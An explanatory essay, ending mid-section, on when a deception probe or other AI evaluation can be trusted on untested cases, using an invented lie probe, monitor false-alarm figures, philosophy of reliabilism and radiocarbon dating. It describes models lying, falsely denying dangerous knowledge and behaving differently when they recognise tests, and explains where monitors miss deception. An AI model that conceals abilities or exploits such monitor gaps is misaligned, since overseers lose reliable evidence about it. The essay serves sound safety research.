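# Trusting an AI evaluation beyond its track record: when an explanation of why it works is enough

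## What it means to trust an evaluation on cases where it has not been checked

An AI evaluation is a procedure that gives a verdict or a score about an AI system. A benchmark counts a model's right answers to a fixed set of questions. In a behavioural test, evaluators place the model in a situation and record what it does. A monitor runs alongside a model in everyday use and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Developers rely on these results when they decide whether to release a model and what to let it do.

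Any of these procedures can be wrong, so careful users check the verdicts against what they know to be true by other means. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators who let software grade a model's answers to compare the grades with human judgements on a representative sample. The cases checked in this way make up the evaluation's track record. According to the same guidance, an evaluation lacks construct validity if it measures something other than the intended concept, and it lacks external validity if results obtained under test conditions do not hold in real ones.

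A track record is evidence on both counts for the kinds of case it contains. People then use the evaluation on other kinds of case, often because those are the ones they were worried about. The question is whether knowing why an evaluation works can justify relying on it for those cases, or only further checking can.

### How a linear probe works

One kind of evaluation uses the model's internal computations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, often thousands of them, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and outputs a score for some property, such as lying. In a linear probe, the score is a weighted sum of the activations. If we picture the activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, the weights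 define a direction in that space, and the score measures how far along that direction the point lies.

Building a probe starts with activations from labelled examples. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, used about 200 simple statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. They fed each statement to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, as if the model had said it. They did this twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They recorded the activations at layer 20 and labelled them by the instruction. Because the statement was the same both times, the probe could not learn to tell true sentences from false ones. They also dropped the last five tokens, so that the activations came from the part of the sentence before "largest" or "smallest".

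The next step is to find the direction that separates the two groups, and there are two common ways to do it. Logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1,

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

with x the activations, w the weights and b a constant. A computer then adjusts w and b until p comes out near 1 on the deceptive examples and near 0 on the honest ones, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes. The other way needs no such search. One averages the activations of each group and subtracts:

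θ = μ(deceptive) − μ(honest).

The difference of the two means, θ, then serves as the direction.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can find different directions. Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe how this can happen in *The Geometry of Truth*. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression will tilt its direction to cancel the interference from the unrelated feature. This tilted direction separates the training examples very well, but it is no longer the direction of truth, which the difference of means would have found. In their experiments on plain factual sentences, such as which country a city is in, the two kinds of probe classified statements about equally well. However, shifting the activations along the difference-of-means direction did more to change whether the model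 treated a statement as true. Two probes can therefore have similar track records but measure along different directions.

Once we have a direction, we can score new text by computing a weighted sum for each token. The simplest way to combine these sums is to average them, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses as a baseline. Others take the highest token score, because a short suspicious passage in a long innocent text may barely raise the average.

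Finally, someone must choose a threshold, the score above which the probe raises an alarm. Zero is a natural choice for a difference-of-means probe if the activations centre on zero, and *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses it to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted total of missed attacks and false alarms on a separate set of prompts, with some false alarms weighted most heavily.

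Google already uses probes of this kind in Gemini to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks. They take very little extra compute, because the model computes its activations anyway. But fitting a probe only finds a correlation. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output. They advise treating a successful probe as a source of hypotheses about the network, which other experiments must confirm.

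### AUROC and the false-alarm rate

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, a hypothetical probe might give four lies the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and five honest answers the scores 0.6, 0.3, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in 19 of the 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer. The exception is the lie at 0.4 paired with the honest answer at 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 19/20, or 0.95.

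A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means that it tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Natarajan and colleagues got a score of 0.374 when they tried a probe with the standard pair of instructions on one part of MASK, a benchmark that gives models an incentive to lie.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but using a probe in practice requires setting one. With a threshold of 0.65, the made-up probe catches three of the four lies and raises no false alarms. Catching the fourth requires lowering the threshold below 0.4, which also flags the honest answer that scored 0.6, one of five honest answers, for a false-alarm rate of 20%.

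A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most deception when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests AI agents that use software tools to carry out tasks under pressure, and includes a probe for reports of work that the agent never did. On 37 runs with such false reports and 295 without, the AUROC was 0.979. With the threshold set so that 1% of neutral turns raised an alarm, the probe caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs (7 of the 37). At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. Whether 5% is tolerable depends on the number of turns being monitored. At that setting, a monitor that watches a million honest turns a day would produce 50,000 false alarms for someone to review.

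### Why the labels run out

All these figures require labelled cases, where somebody knows the truth. A deception probe often does almost perfectly on cases like those it was fitted to. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.998 on its own data at every model size it tested. Problems arise on cases unlike those, though for some of them labels are expensive but obtainable. Kramár and colleagues found that probes fitted on short prompts did badly on long ones, which they could measure because they had long prompts and knew which were attacks. Fitting the probes on long prompts would have raised the cost of training more than tenfold, so they designed probes that handled length better, and they could check those too.

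Money does not obviously help with the cases that worry safety researchers most. Nobody has a set of labelled lies from a model more capable than today's, and it is hard to say how to make one even for today's models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Labelling an answer as deceptive in this sense requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

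Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that existing test sets often leave both unclear. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure and described its own ramrod posture and steady voice. MASK would count this as dishonest, but it reads like fiction by a model that knows it is writing fiction. In another experiment, the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very difficult to convince it otherwise. They concluded that the instruction had probably changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its false statements were not lies.

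One could instead count an answer as deceptive only when the model's written reasoning contains a plan to deceive. This works well for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated deceptions without writing them out. But it labels every unwritten deception as honest, and a more capable model may have less need to write its plans down. A more modest remedy is to look for any lie, meaning a statement the model believes to be false, whether or not it serves a strategy. Such lies are easier to produce, though the labeller still has to establish what the model believes. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether a detector fitted on simple lies works on strategic ones, though they do not claim that it will fail.

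A second obstacle is that testers cannot fully stage a dangerous situation. A responsible laboratory would not give a model a real opportunity to help release a pathogen just to test whether its monitor notices, so it has to build an imitation, and models can often tell. When Smith and colleagues showed several Google models the instructions from MASK and asked whether such instructions were likely to appear in real use, the larger and newer models mostly found them unconvincing. Asked who had probably written them, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often said an AI researcher had. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it, so even an accurate label on a staged case applies to a somewhat different kind of case from the real one.

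The third obstacle is time. The developer will want to use the evaluation on its next model, which does not exist yet. A probe's direction is specific to one network's activations, so the developer will have to fit a new probe to the new model, and the existing track record will apply only to the old probe. Behavioural tests transfer more easily, since the same questions can be put to any model, but Smith and colleagues warn that a test that works well for one model may not work for another that responds to the questions differently. The developer can start collecting labels for the new model only once it is running, and by then the developer may already have made some of the decisions that depended on the evaluation.

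### An invented example: the lie probe with a perfect record

Suppose a safety team at an AI company has fitted a linear probe to detect lies in the company's model. The team tested the probe on 300 answers in which the model had lied about the world. In one, the model gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, although it reliably named Canberra when it had no reason to lie. The probe flagged all 300. The team had already set the threshold so that the probe flagged only 1% of a separate batch of honest answers, which rules out the possibility that it flagged every answer it was given.

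The company now also wants to use the probe in its tests for dangerous knowledge. When testers ask how to purify a certain toxin, the model says it does not know. This may be true, but if it is false, the model is concealing an ability that would affect how the company releases it. The team proposes to run the probe on these answers and believe the model whenever the probe's score stays below the threshold.

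None of the 300 checked answers was of this kind. Anyone with an atlas can see that the sentence about Sydney is false, but "I don't know" is a claim about the model itself. To check it, we would already have to know what the model knows, which is what the test was meant to find out. Some false denials may not even be lies. Smith and colleagues mention that models trained to refuse some requests sometimes deny abilities they plainly have in other contexts, and that whether the models are aware of having these abilities is an open question.

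Whoever must approve or reject the proposal could respond in three ways. One is to trust the probe on its record alone, on the grounds that it has caught every lie it was tested on, a false denial is a lie, and people rely on many instruments they cannot explain. How much 300 successes can support, even for further answers of the same kind, is a statistical question.

Another response is to trust the probe because of an explanation of why it works. Suppose the team had good evidence that the model internally represents its own statement as untrue whenever it lies, that the probe detects this representation, and that the same thing happens when the model falsely denies knowing something. The team would then have reason to expect the probe to work on denials, even though its record contains none. This would be an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because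 it would, if true, explain the evidence better than the available alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of someone who finds crumbs, butter and an empty milk carton on the kitchen table in the morning and concludes that a housemate had a midnight snack, without having any statistics about such cases.

The third response is to withhold trust and treat the probe's output on denials as no evidence either way until somebody has tested it on denials known to be true or false. This protects the company from believing a false "I don't know" because the probe failed to go off. But the company can't rely on the probe in the meantime, so it must either find another way to learn what the model knows or act as though the model could explain how to purify the toxin.

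## What a track record supports on its own

Before asking whether 300 caught lies are enough to justify believing the model's "I don't know", the safety team has to say what it wants to infer from them. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow a procedure for this from psychological and educational testing, where examiners have long argued from test scores to things that no test observes directly, such as general cognitive ability. The procedure has four steps:

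1. Define the intended inference, including the range of cases it covers.
2. Specify the conditions under which the inference would be valid.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition.
4. Constrain the inference to what the evidence supports, then go through the steps again.

On this approach, validity is a property of the inference drawn from a test score, not of the test itself. The same score can be good evidence for one conclusion and no evidence for another, so asking whether a probe is valid makes little sense without specifying the conclusion it is meant to support.

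In the invented example, if the model denies knowing how to purify the toxin and the denial gets a low score, the team wants to infer that the model is not lying. That inference requires the probe to catch nearly all false denials. The team must therefore extend the probe's results on the 300 checked lies first to other lies of the same kind, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call a generalization, and then to false denials, which they call an extrapolation.

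### What 300 successes without a failure show

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together are enough to generalize from test cases to future ones. The test cases must be independent of the instrument, so the team cannot have used them to fit the probe. They must also be independent random draws from the same source as the future cases. There must be enough of them that the sample error rate is close to the long-run error rate.

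If these conditions hold, we can work out how much a perfect record shows. Let p be the chance that the probe misses a lie of the checked kind. The chance that it misses none of 300 is (1 − p)^300. This shrinks quickly as p grows, and the usual practice is to rule out any p that would make the observed record less than 5% likely. The largest p that survives is the solution of

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

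So the team can be 95% confident that the probe misses no more than about 1% of such lies. If the probe missed 5% of them, the chance of a perfect record would be about two in ten million.

The calculation assumes that the probe was chosen without using the 300 lies and that each lie is an independent test. If the team had fitted forty probes, tried them all on the 300 lies and kept the one that did best, some of its success might be luck. Or suppose the 300 lies were answers to only 30 questions, each asked in ten different wordings, and the probe gave the same result for every wording of a question. The record would then amount to 30 independent cases, and the bound would rise from 1% to 9.5%.

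Now suppose that a fifth of the model's future lies are false denials of knowledge, which the team has never checked. The record puts no limit on how many of these the probe misses, so the bound has to allow for all of them:

0.8 × 0.99% + 0.2 × 100% ≈ 20.8%.

The bound on the overall miss rate is therefore about 21%. Catching 3,000 lies of the old kind instead of 300 would lower the bound only to 20.1%, because almost all of it comes from the unchecked fifth.

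This is a worst case, not a forecast, and the probe may well catch every false denial. But the record supports the team's actual proposal less than the 21% suggests. In these tests, the team would use the probe only on denials, so every case would be unchecked, and for unchecked cases the record alone gives a bound of 100%.

### ImageNet, where rankings carried over and accuracy did not

Extrapolation requires evidence from outside the original source of cases. For a benchmark, Freiesleben and Zezulka ask that scores stay similar on other relevant tasks and data, and that a score on one metric give information about scores on others. Their main example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Developers of image classifiers competed on it, and the best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Many researchers took this as a measure of progress in image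 classification generally.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether existing models would score as well on a new test set, built by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, equal to about five years of progress in the field. The drop was smaller for newer, more accurate models, which is not what one would expect if developers had gradually tuned their models to the old test set through repeated use. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the models generalized poorly to them.

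However, a model that beat another on the old images generally beat it on the new ones too. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite several other image collections on which accuracy also fell sharply while the rankings stayed the same. They therefore conclude that an ImageNet score is good evidence that one model will classify other images better than another, but poor evidence of how many images a model will get right.

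*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains much of the drop. ImageNet's creators showed each candidate image to several people and kept it if most of them agreed that it fitted its label. Recht and colleagues matched their new images to the old ones on this rate of agreement, which they estimated from about ten people per image. An estimate from ten people is noisy, and the noise does not cancel out. The paper compares this to tossing coins. If we toss a large pile of fair coins ten times each and keep those that land heads every time, the coins we keep will look just like two-headed coins until we toss them again. The new images came from a pool of mostly worse candidates, so those that scored well had more often done so by luck than the old images had.

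Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 people and found average agreement of 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. This makes the classifiers look better, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on "cases of the same kind". Careful researchers tried to collect the same kind of image and measured the property that mattered most, yet their set still differed enough to lower the models' scores by about eight points.

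Suppose the team had several lie probes and had found, over many kinds of lie, that the probe that did best on one kind also did best on the next. The ImageNet result suggests that the team could then reasonably choose its best probe for use on denials, but could not assume that the 1% miss rate would hold there. The proposal to believe the model depends on that miss rate.

### Trusting what nobody can explain

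A defender of the track record can accept all of this and still object that it sets too high a standard, since people often rely on things they can't explain and are usually right to. Reliabilism, a view in philosophy, supports this objection. It holds that a belief is justified when the process that produced it is reliable, whether or not anyone can say why. Newman (2009), in *The No-Miracles Argument, reliabilism, and a methodological version of the generality problem*, explains part of its appeal. Someone who learned the ideal gas law from a good source seems justified in believing it, even if they've forgotten the source or couldn't explain why it was reliable. If justification required a full account of one's sources, almost nobody would be justified in believing anything.

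The history of instruments supports the reliabilist. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, points out that seventeenth-century astronomers did not know how their lenses magnified and that the optics of the day could not explain refraction, yet Galileo steadily improved his telescopes. Alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before anyone had the concept of pH. Scientists long relied on mercury thermometers because they had observed that the expansion of mercury correlated with temperature.

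In some areas of medicine, doctors still prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody knows, because trials have shown that the drugs work. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) is the usual reference for the argument that they are right to do so and that we could treat AI in the same way. *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* (Ratti and Zuchowski) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned about 80,000 women to have their breast scans read either by two people or by one person and an AI system. Detection rates were similar and the AI reduced the readers' workload. These results give a hospital with similar patients and scanners a good reason to use the system, even if nobody has examined how it works.

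But Ratti and Zuchowski also discuss how a track record can go out of date. A classifier might learn to recognise COVID-19 from coughing, fever and loss of smell. If the virus mutates and the symptoms change, the classifier will start to fail, and a user who does not know that it relies on those symptoms will have no warning.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) develops reliabilism into a theory of when to trust algorithms, which he calls computational reliabilism. He defines reliability as a tendency to produce true outputs most of the time, and says that this is more than a track record. People can judge that tendency from three groups of indicators, none of which requires tracing how the algorithm reached a particular output. The first covers technical performance, including accuracy, validation against independent data and the past success of the methods used. The second covers the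 science behind the algorithm, such as whether subject experts helped build it and whether its categories match established theory. The third covers how the wider community has tested, debated and replicated its results.

Durán's examples show why he wants more than accuracy. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It reached an AUROC of 0.954. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, it did no better than guessing, which suggested that overfitting did not explain the original result. Durán argues that the network still gives no reason to believe that a person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and no accepted theory connects it to the distance between someone's eyes. He also discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended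 cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Durán concludes that an algorithm can be reliable in one place and not in another.

These examples are convincing, but they weaken the idea that a record is enough. Durán rejects the face classifier because of what we know about crime and faces, which is a reason to doubt that the classifier works by detecting criminality. A reliabilism strong enough to handle such cases therefore uses the kind of knowledge that an explanation would contain. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, makes the related objection that an account of an artifact's reliability has to include the artifact's internal features.

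### Which cases the reliability belongs to

Reliabilism also faces the generality problem, which Conee and Feldman (1998) illustrate with an ordinary case. Smith looks out of the house, sees a maple tree and believes that one is nearby. The belief seems justified, so the process behind it should be reliable. But that process was an instance of seeing, of seeing a tree, of recognising a maple by its leaves, and of looking out of a window on that particular afternoon. A single event turns out either right or wrong, so only a type of process can have a success rate, and each of these types has a different one.

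Newman describes how the type can be defined too narrowly or too broadly. If it contains only the present case, its reliability is 100% if the belief is true and 0% if it is false, so the figure is useless unless we already know whether the belief is true. If the type is very broad, it groups together beliefs that clearly differ in quality. For example, "the verdict of a linear probe" covers both the probe that did almost perfectly on its own data and the one that ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies on part of MASK.

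The verdict on the invented probe depends on which type we choose. The probe has an excellent record as a detector of lies about the world and no record as a detector of false denials. As a detector of lies in general, it has succeeded 300 times out of 300, but only on lies about the world. Which type should we use when the model says it does not know how to purify the toxin?

The philosopher James Beebe proposes a statistical answer, in which the right type is the broadest one that cannot be divided further by a factor that affects the success rate. Dutant and Olsson prove in *Is there a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* that this rule either fails to pick out a definite type or keeps dividing until every type contains only successes or only failures, so that "reliable" just means "true". Another option is to count only cases similar to the present one, but then we would need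 to know which similarities matter for the probe. A false "I don't know", for example, is similar to the lie about Sydney in being a lie, but different in being about the model itself.

A reliabilist can reply that there may be a fact about which type matters even if nobody can identify it, and that the belief is justified if the process is in fact reliable. This may be a good answer to the philosopher's question of what justification is, but it doesn't help the person who must approve or reject the team's proposal find out whether the probe is reliable for denials.

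### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede thinks scientists are often right to trust deep learning, the kind of machine learning that trains large neural networks, but he argues that none of the familiar reasons for trust explains why. A record of success on test data is not enough, in his view, because training can produce many different networks that do equally well on the test and then behave differently in use. The two ways of fitting a probe that Marks and Tegmark compared are a small example. Real-world data also often contains far more unusual cases than a normal distribution would, so even a large test set will leave many of them out.

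We trust instruments for reasons other than their track record. A Geiger counter is reliable because a physical process connects the radiation to the reading. Radiation knocks an electron loose from a gas in an electric field, that electron frees others, and the counter registers the resulting charge. Early telescopes were reliable for the same reason, although nobody could describe the process. A computer simulation is reliable because its designers chose its equations and numerical methods and know under what conditions those methods work. Duede argues that a neural network has neither basis for trust, because it is a mathematical function and not a physical link to what it predicts, and nobody chose or knows the rules it learned.

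The comparison with experts fails too. A physicist who can't follow a proof may still accept the theorem because a respected mathematician vouches for it. This is reasonable only because other mathematicians can check the proof. Even if there are reasons behind a neural network's outputs, nobody can check them in this way. Duede concludes that trust in deep learning must rest on something new, and sees promise in the experimental methods that researchers have begun to use on the networks.

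His argument needs changes before it applies to a probe. A network that predicts the weather has no physical connection to the weather, but a lie probe is causally connected to what it measures, because the model's own computation produces the activations that the probe takes as input. In this respect the probe resembles a thermometer. But mercury freezes at about −39 °C, and a perfect record from a thousand summer days would not reveal this. To trust the thermometer in a new climate, we need some reason to think that the mercury will behave the same way there. The team has no such reason to think that the probe will work on denials of knowledge as it did on lies about capitals.

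### When a record would have been different

In *Tracking Track Records*, Lipton (2000) proposes a test that explains more exactly why 300 successes are strong evidence about one kind of lie and little or no evidence about another. The evidence has to track the conclusion, so that if the conclusion had been false, we would not have had the evidence and would not have drawn the inference. A working thermometer passes because it would have shown something else if the temperature had been different. For an instrument's record, the test is whether the record would have been worse if the instrument had been unreliable in the cases we now care about.

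The invented probe passes easily for further lies of the kind already checked. If it had been missing 5% of them, some misses would almost certainly have turned up among the 300, by the same reasoning that gave the 1% bound. There is no such guarantee for false denials. A probe blind to them might still have caught every lie about capitals and the like, and its record would then look exactly as it does now.

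In Lipton's own example, all the ravens observed in Britain are black, but it would be unsafe to conclude that Arctic ravens are too. If Arctic ravens were white, their local environment would be the reason, and British ravens would still be black. Observing more British ravens would not help, just as catching another 2,700 lies about the world hardly lowered the bound.

He also warns against using an instrument's own readings to certify it. Suppose somebody argues that a gauge is reliable because all its past readings were correct, but their only evidence that the readings were correct is the gauge itself. The argument is worthless, because they would have reached the same conclusion with a broken gauge. In the invented example, the team would make this mistake if it ran the probe on 500 denials, got a low score for each, and added 500 correct verdicts to the record. It would make a less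 obvious version of the mistake if it checked the probe's verdicts against a second probe fitted to the same examples. If both probes had learned to respond to the same irrelevant feature, they would agree and both be wrong.

Lipton admits that his test is too simple as it stands. It has trouble, for example, with good inferences that have false conclusions. But he thinks we cannot replace it with a method's overall success rate, because a self-certifying argument can use a method that usually works and still be worthless.

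The test is also hard to apply, because we have to judge what the record would have been if the probe had failed on denials. Lipton notes that such judgements depend on background beliefs. With ravens, we know enough about plumage and climate to see that the British birds are weak evidence. With the probe, the judgement depends on what it responds to. If it detects something that happens in the model whenever the model makes a statement it represents as untrue, then a probe that failed on denials would probably have failed on some of the 300 lies as well. If it detects a conflict between the model's answer and a well-known fact, it could fail on every denial and still have caught all 300. The record is the same in both cases, so the team cannot use it to tell which is true.

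## How an explanation could extend trust to new cases

The safety team in the invented example cannot tell from its 300 successes whether the lie probe will work when the model falsely says "I don't know". An explanation of those successes might help. The argument would have three steps:

1. The probe caught all 300 lies about the world. The best explanation is that the model internally represents its own statement as untrue whenever it lies, and that the probe detects this representation.
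2. The model also represents its statement as untrue when it falsely denies knowing something.
3. Therefore the probe will flag false denials too.

Philosophers call this reasoning explanationist because the record supports the conclusion through something that would explain the record. The first step is an inference to the best explanation. According to Cabrera's *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Gilbert Harman appears to have coined that term in 1965.

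Harman thought that even simple extrapolation works like this. According to *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, he held that we may infer "all A's are B's" from "all observed A's are B's" when the general claim is the best explanation of what we observed. Lipton gives an example where the general claim is not the best explanation. If his assistants know that he wants all ravens to be black and show him only black ones, his observations are no evidence about ravens in general.

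The second step could be false even if the first is true. A model might produce "I don't know" as a stock phrase for refusing a request, without representing it as either true or false. The 300 lies about the world don't test this possibility, so the second step needs other evidence.

Lipton finds the same pattern in how we judge people. When someone has told us several falsehoods, we first infer that they are dishonest or incompetent, and from this we infer that their next statement is unreliable. Which of the two we infer affects whether we should distrust them on other subjects. Someone who gave us wrong directions because they don't know the town may be accurate about their own family, while someone who did it to get rid of us may lie about other things too.

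He also discusses an argument of this form that fails at both steps: all past scientific theories have turned out false, so scientists must be incompetent, so today's theories are probably false too. The first step fails because science works by proposing theories and discarding the ones that fail, so we would expect a series of false theories even from competent scientists. The second fails because, even if past scientists had been incompetent, today's have more data, better instruments and the lessons of earlier mistakes. Likewise, the argument about the probe fails if something else explains its record, or if the mechanism behind the record does not operate in the new cases.

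### Radiocarbon dating

Radiocarbon dating is a case in which scientists relied on an explanation far beyond the samples they could check. Cosmic rays produce carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, in the atmosphere. Plants absorb it, and animals take it in by eating plants. When an organism dies it stops taking in carbon, and the carbon-14 it contains decays, halving about every 5,730 years. The age of a sample is therefore

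t = (T / ln 2) × ln(A₀ / A),

where T is the half-life, A is the proportion of carbon-14 in the sample's carbon now, and A₀ is the proportion when the organism died.

James Arnold and Willard Libby tested the method in *Age Determinations by Radiocarbon Content* (1949) on wood and other material whose age they knew from historical records or tree rings. The oldest samples, from Egyptian tombs, were about 4,600 years old. In his 1960 Nobel lecture, Libby recalled that they had expected to find samples of known age going back 30,000 years, and were shocked when their advisers told them history went back only 5,000. They had to rely on physics to date anything older.

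Scientists had good reason to trust carbon dating on wood several times as old as the Egyptian wood it had worked for. A carbon-14 atom has the same chance of decaying in the next year however long it has existed, and physicists had seen many other radioactive elements decay in this way. The same process would therefore operate in the older wood. Laboratories now date samples up to about 50,000 years old, and the decay law has held.

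Nobody can go back and measure A₀, so Libby also assumed, wrongly, that the atmosphere had always contained the same proportion of carbon-14. In 1958 the Dutch physicist Hessel de Vries reported from tree rings that this proportion had varied by a percent or two within the last few centuries. According to the formula, a 1% error in A₀ shifts the calculated age by about 80 years. Hans Suess then measured carbon-14 in bristlecone pines from California, whose overlapping ring patterns let researchers count back more than 7,000 years. Wood that grew 7,000 years ago came out about 900 years too young. A slightly wrong half-life caused a small part of the error, and the changing atmosphere caused the rest.

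Arnold and Libby's own checks could hardly have revealed this. Their first measurement of wood from the tomb of the pharaoh Djoser gave an age of 3,979 years, give or take 350, while historians put it at about 4,650. Their result was too young, as we would now expect, but the margin of error was too wide to show that anything was wrong with the theory.

Researchers kept the method and corrected A₀. Their 2020 calibration curve uses tree rings for roughly the last 14,000 years and other records, such as cave deposits and lake sediments, back to 55,000 years ago. They could do this because the explanation included A₀ as a separate quantity, which they could measure using tree rings. If they had known only that the method usually gave the right age for Egyptian wood, they would not have known what to correct. An explanation can also contain assumptions that deserve very different amounts of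 trust. In this case, a great deal of independent evidence supported the decay law, whereas the assumption of a constant atmosphere was mainly a convenient simplification.

### Calculating the chance of a correct verdict

The team is not certain that its explanation is right, so suppose it considers three hypotheses. The first is that the probe tracks belief, meaning that it responds whenever the model makes a statement that the model represents as untrue. The second is that the probe tracks wording, such as a flat, confident phrasing that the 300 lies happened to share and the honest answers lacked. The third, "something else", covers every other explanation that fits the record, including those nobody has thought of.

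Each hypothesis predicts how often the probe will be right in the new cases. To find the overall chance of a correct verdict, we multiply each prediction by the probability of the hypothesis and add up the results:

P(correct on a new case) = Σ P(Hᵢ | record) × P(correct on a new case | Hᵢ).

Here a new case is a false denial, and a correct verdict is an alarm. With invented numbers, the calculation is:

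| Hypothesis | Probability, given the record | Chance of flagging a false denial | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks belief | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| Tracks wording | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Something else | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.605 |

The team should therefore put the probability that the probe will flag a false denial at about 60%. This is much better than having no idea, but far below the 99% that the record supports for lies about the world. To raise that probability to 90%, the team would have to be about 93% confident that the probe tracks belief, if the other two hypotheses kept their relative probabilities.

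More lies of the old kind would not help. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the relative probability of two hypotheses after the record comes in:

P(H₁ | record) / P(H₂ | record) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(record | H₁) / P(record | H₂)].

All three hypotheses predict a perfect record on lies about the world, so the last factor is 1 however long the record is, and the probabilities don't change. The record does let the team dismiss any hypothesis on which the probe would miss even 5% of lies about the world. To choose between the remaining hypotheses, the team needs evidence on which their predictions differ.

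The 60% is also not a success rate that the team would ever observe. If the probe tracks belief, it will catch about 95 of every 100 false denials, and if it tracks wording, about 10. This matters when the team uses the probe repeatedly. Suppose the testers ask about the toxin in ten different ways and the model falsely denies knowing anything each time. If each miss were an independent event with a probability of 39.5%, the chance of missing all ten would be about 1 in 11,000. But if the probe tracks wording, it will probably miss most of them:

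0.5 × 0.05¹⁰ + 0.3 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.105.

The probe has about a 10% chance of flagging nothing all ten times, so asking again gives the team much less reassurance than they might think.

### Where the starting probabilities come from

The result depends on the probabilities the team gave the three hypotheses, which Bayes' theorem does not supply. *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (Huemer, 2009) uses explanation to help choose them. A traditional answer is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to alternatives when we have no reason to prefer one. But we can usually divide up the alternatives in more than one way. For example, someone could argue that the probe has a 50% chance of working on denials because it either works on them or does not.

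Huemer's solution is to apply the principle to whatever comes first in the order of explanation. In his example, somebody draws a marble from a bag, and it is red, blue or green. They then make sure that a lamp is on if the marble is red, and off otherwise. Because the marble determines the state of the lamp, we should give each colour a probability of 1/3, so the lamp also has a 1/3 chance of being on. If we applied the principle to the lamp instead, we would give it a 1/2 chance of being on, because it is either on or off.

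Similarly, whether the probe will flag false denials depends on what it detects. The team should therefore assign probabilities to the three explanations first, then use the formula above to calculate the chance of a correct verdict. If the team had no reason to favour any explanation, each would get 1/3, and that chance would be about 52%.

Huemer argues that ordinary extrapolation depends on the same choice. Suppose we give equal probability to every possible sequence of successes and failures. Then 300 successes tell us nothing about the next case, which still has a 50% chance of success, just as a fair coin does after a run of heads. But if some process gives each case the same chance c of success, this chance comes before the results in the order of explanation. We should therefore treat all values of c between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. The probability of n successes in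 a row is then the average of cⁿ over these values, which is 1/(n + 1), and so

P(next success | n successes) = [1/(n + 2)] / [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

After 300 successes, the formula gives 301/302, or about 99.7%, which is a reasonable estimate of the probe's chance of success on the next lie about a capital city. The formula would give the same estimate for a false denial, but it would be right only if the probe had the same chance of success on denials, which depends on how the probe works.

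Huemer's approach assumes that laws and chances govern what happens. Some philosophers, following David Hume, think that laws merely summarise what happens. If so, individual events are more basic than laws, and his argument no longer supports extrapolation. Huemer also admits that we often do not know what the most basic explanation is. A chemist might carefully assign probabilities to arrangements of atoms and then learn that atoms have parts. Similarly, the team could find that "tracks belief" covers several different processes in the network, only some of which occur when the model denies knowing something.

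### Whether the argument is only induction in disguise

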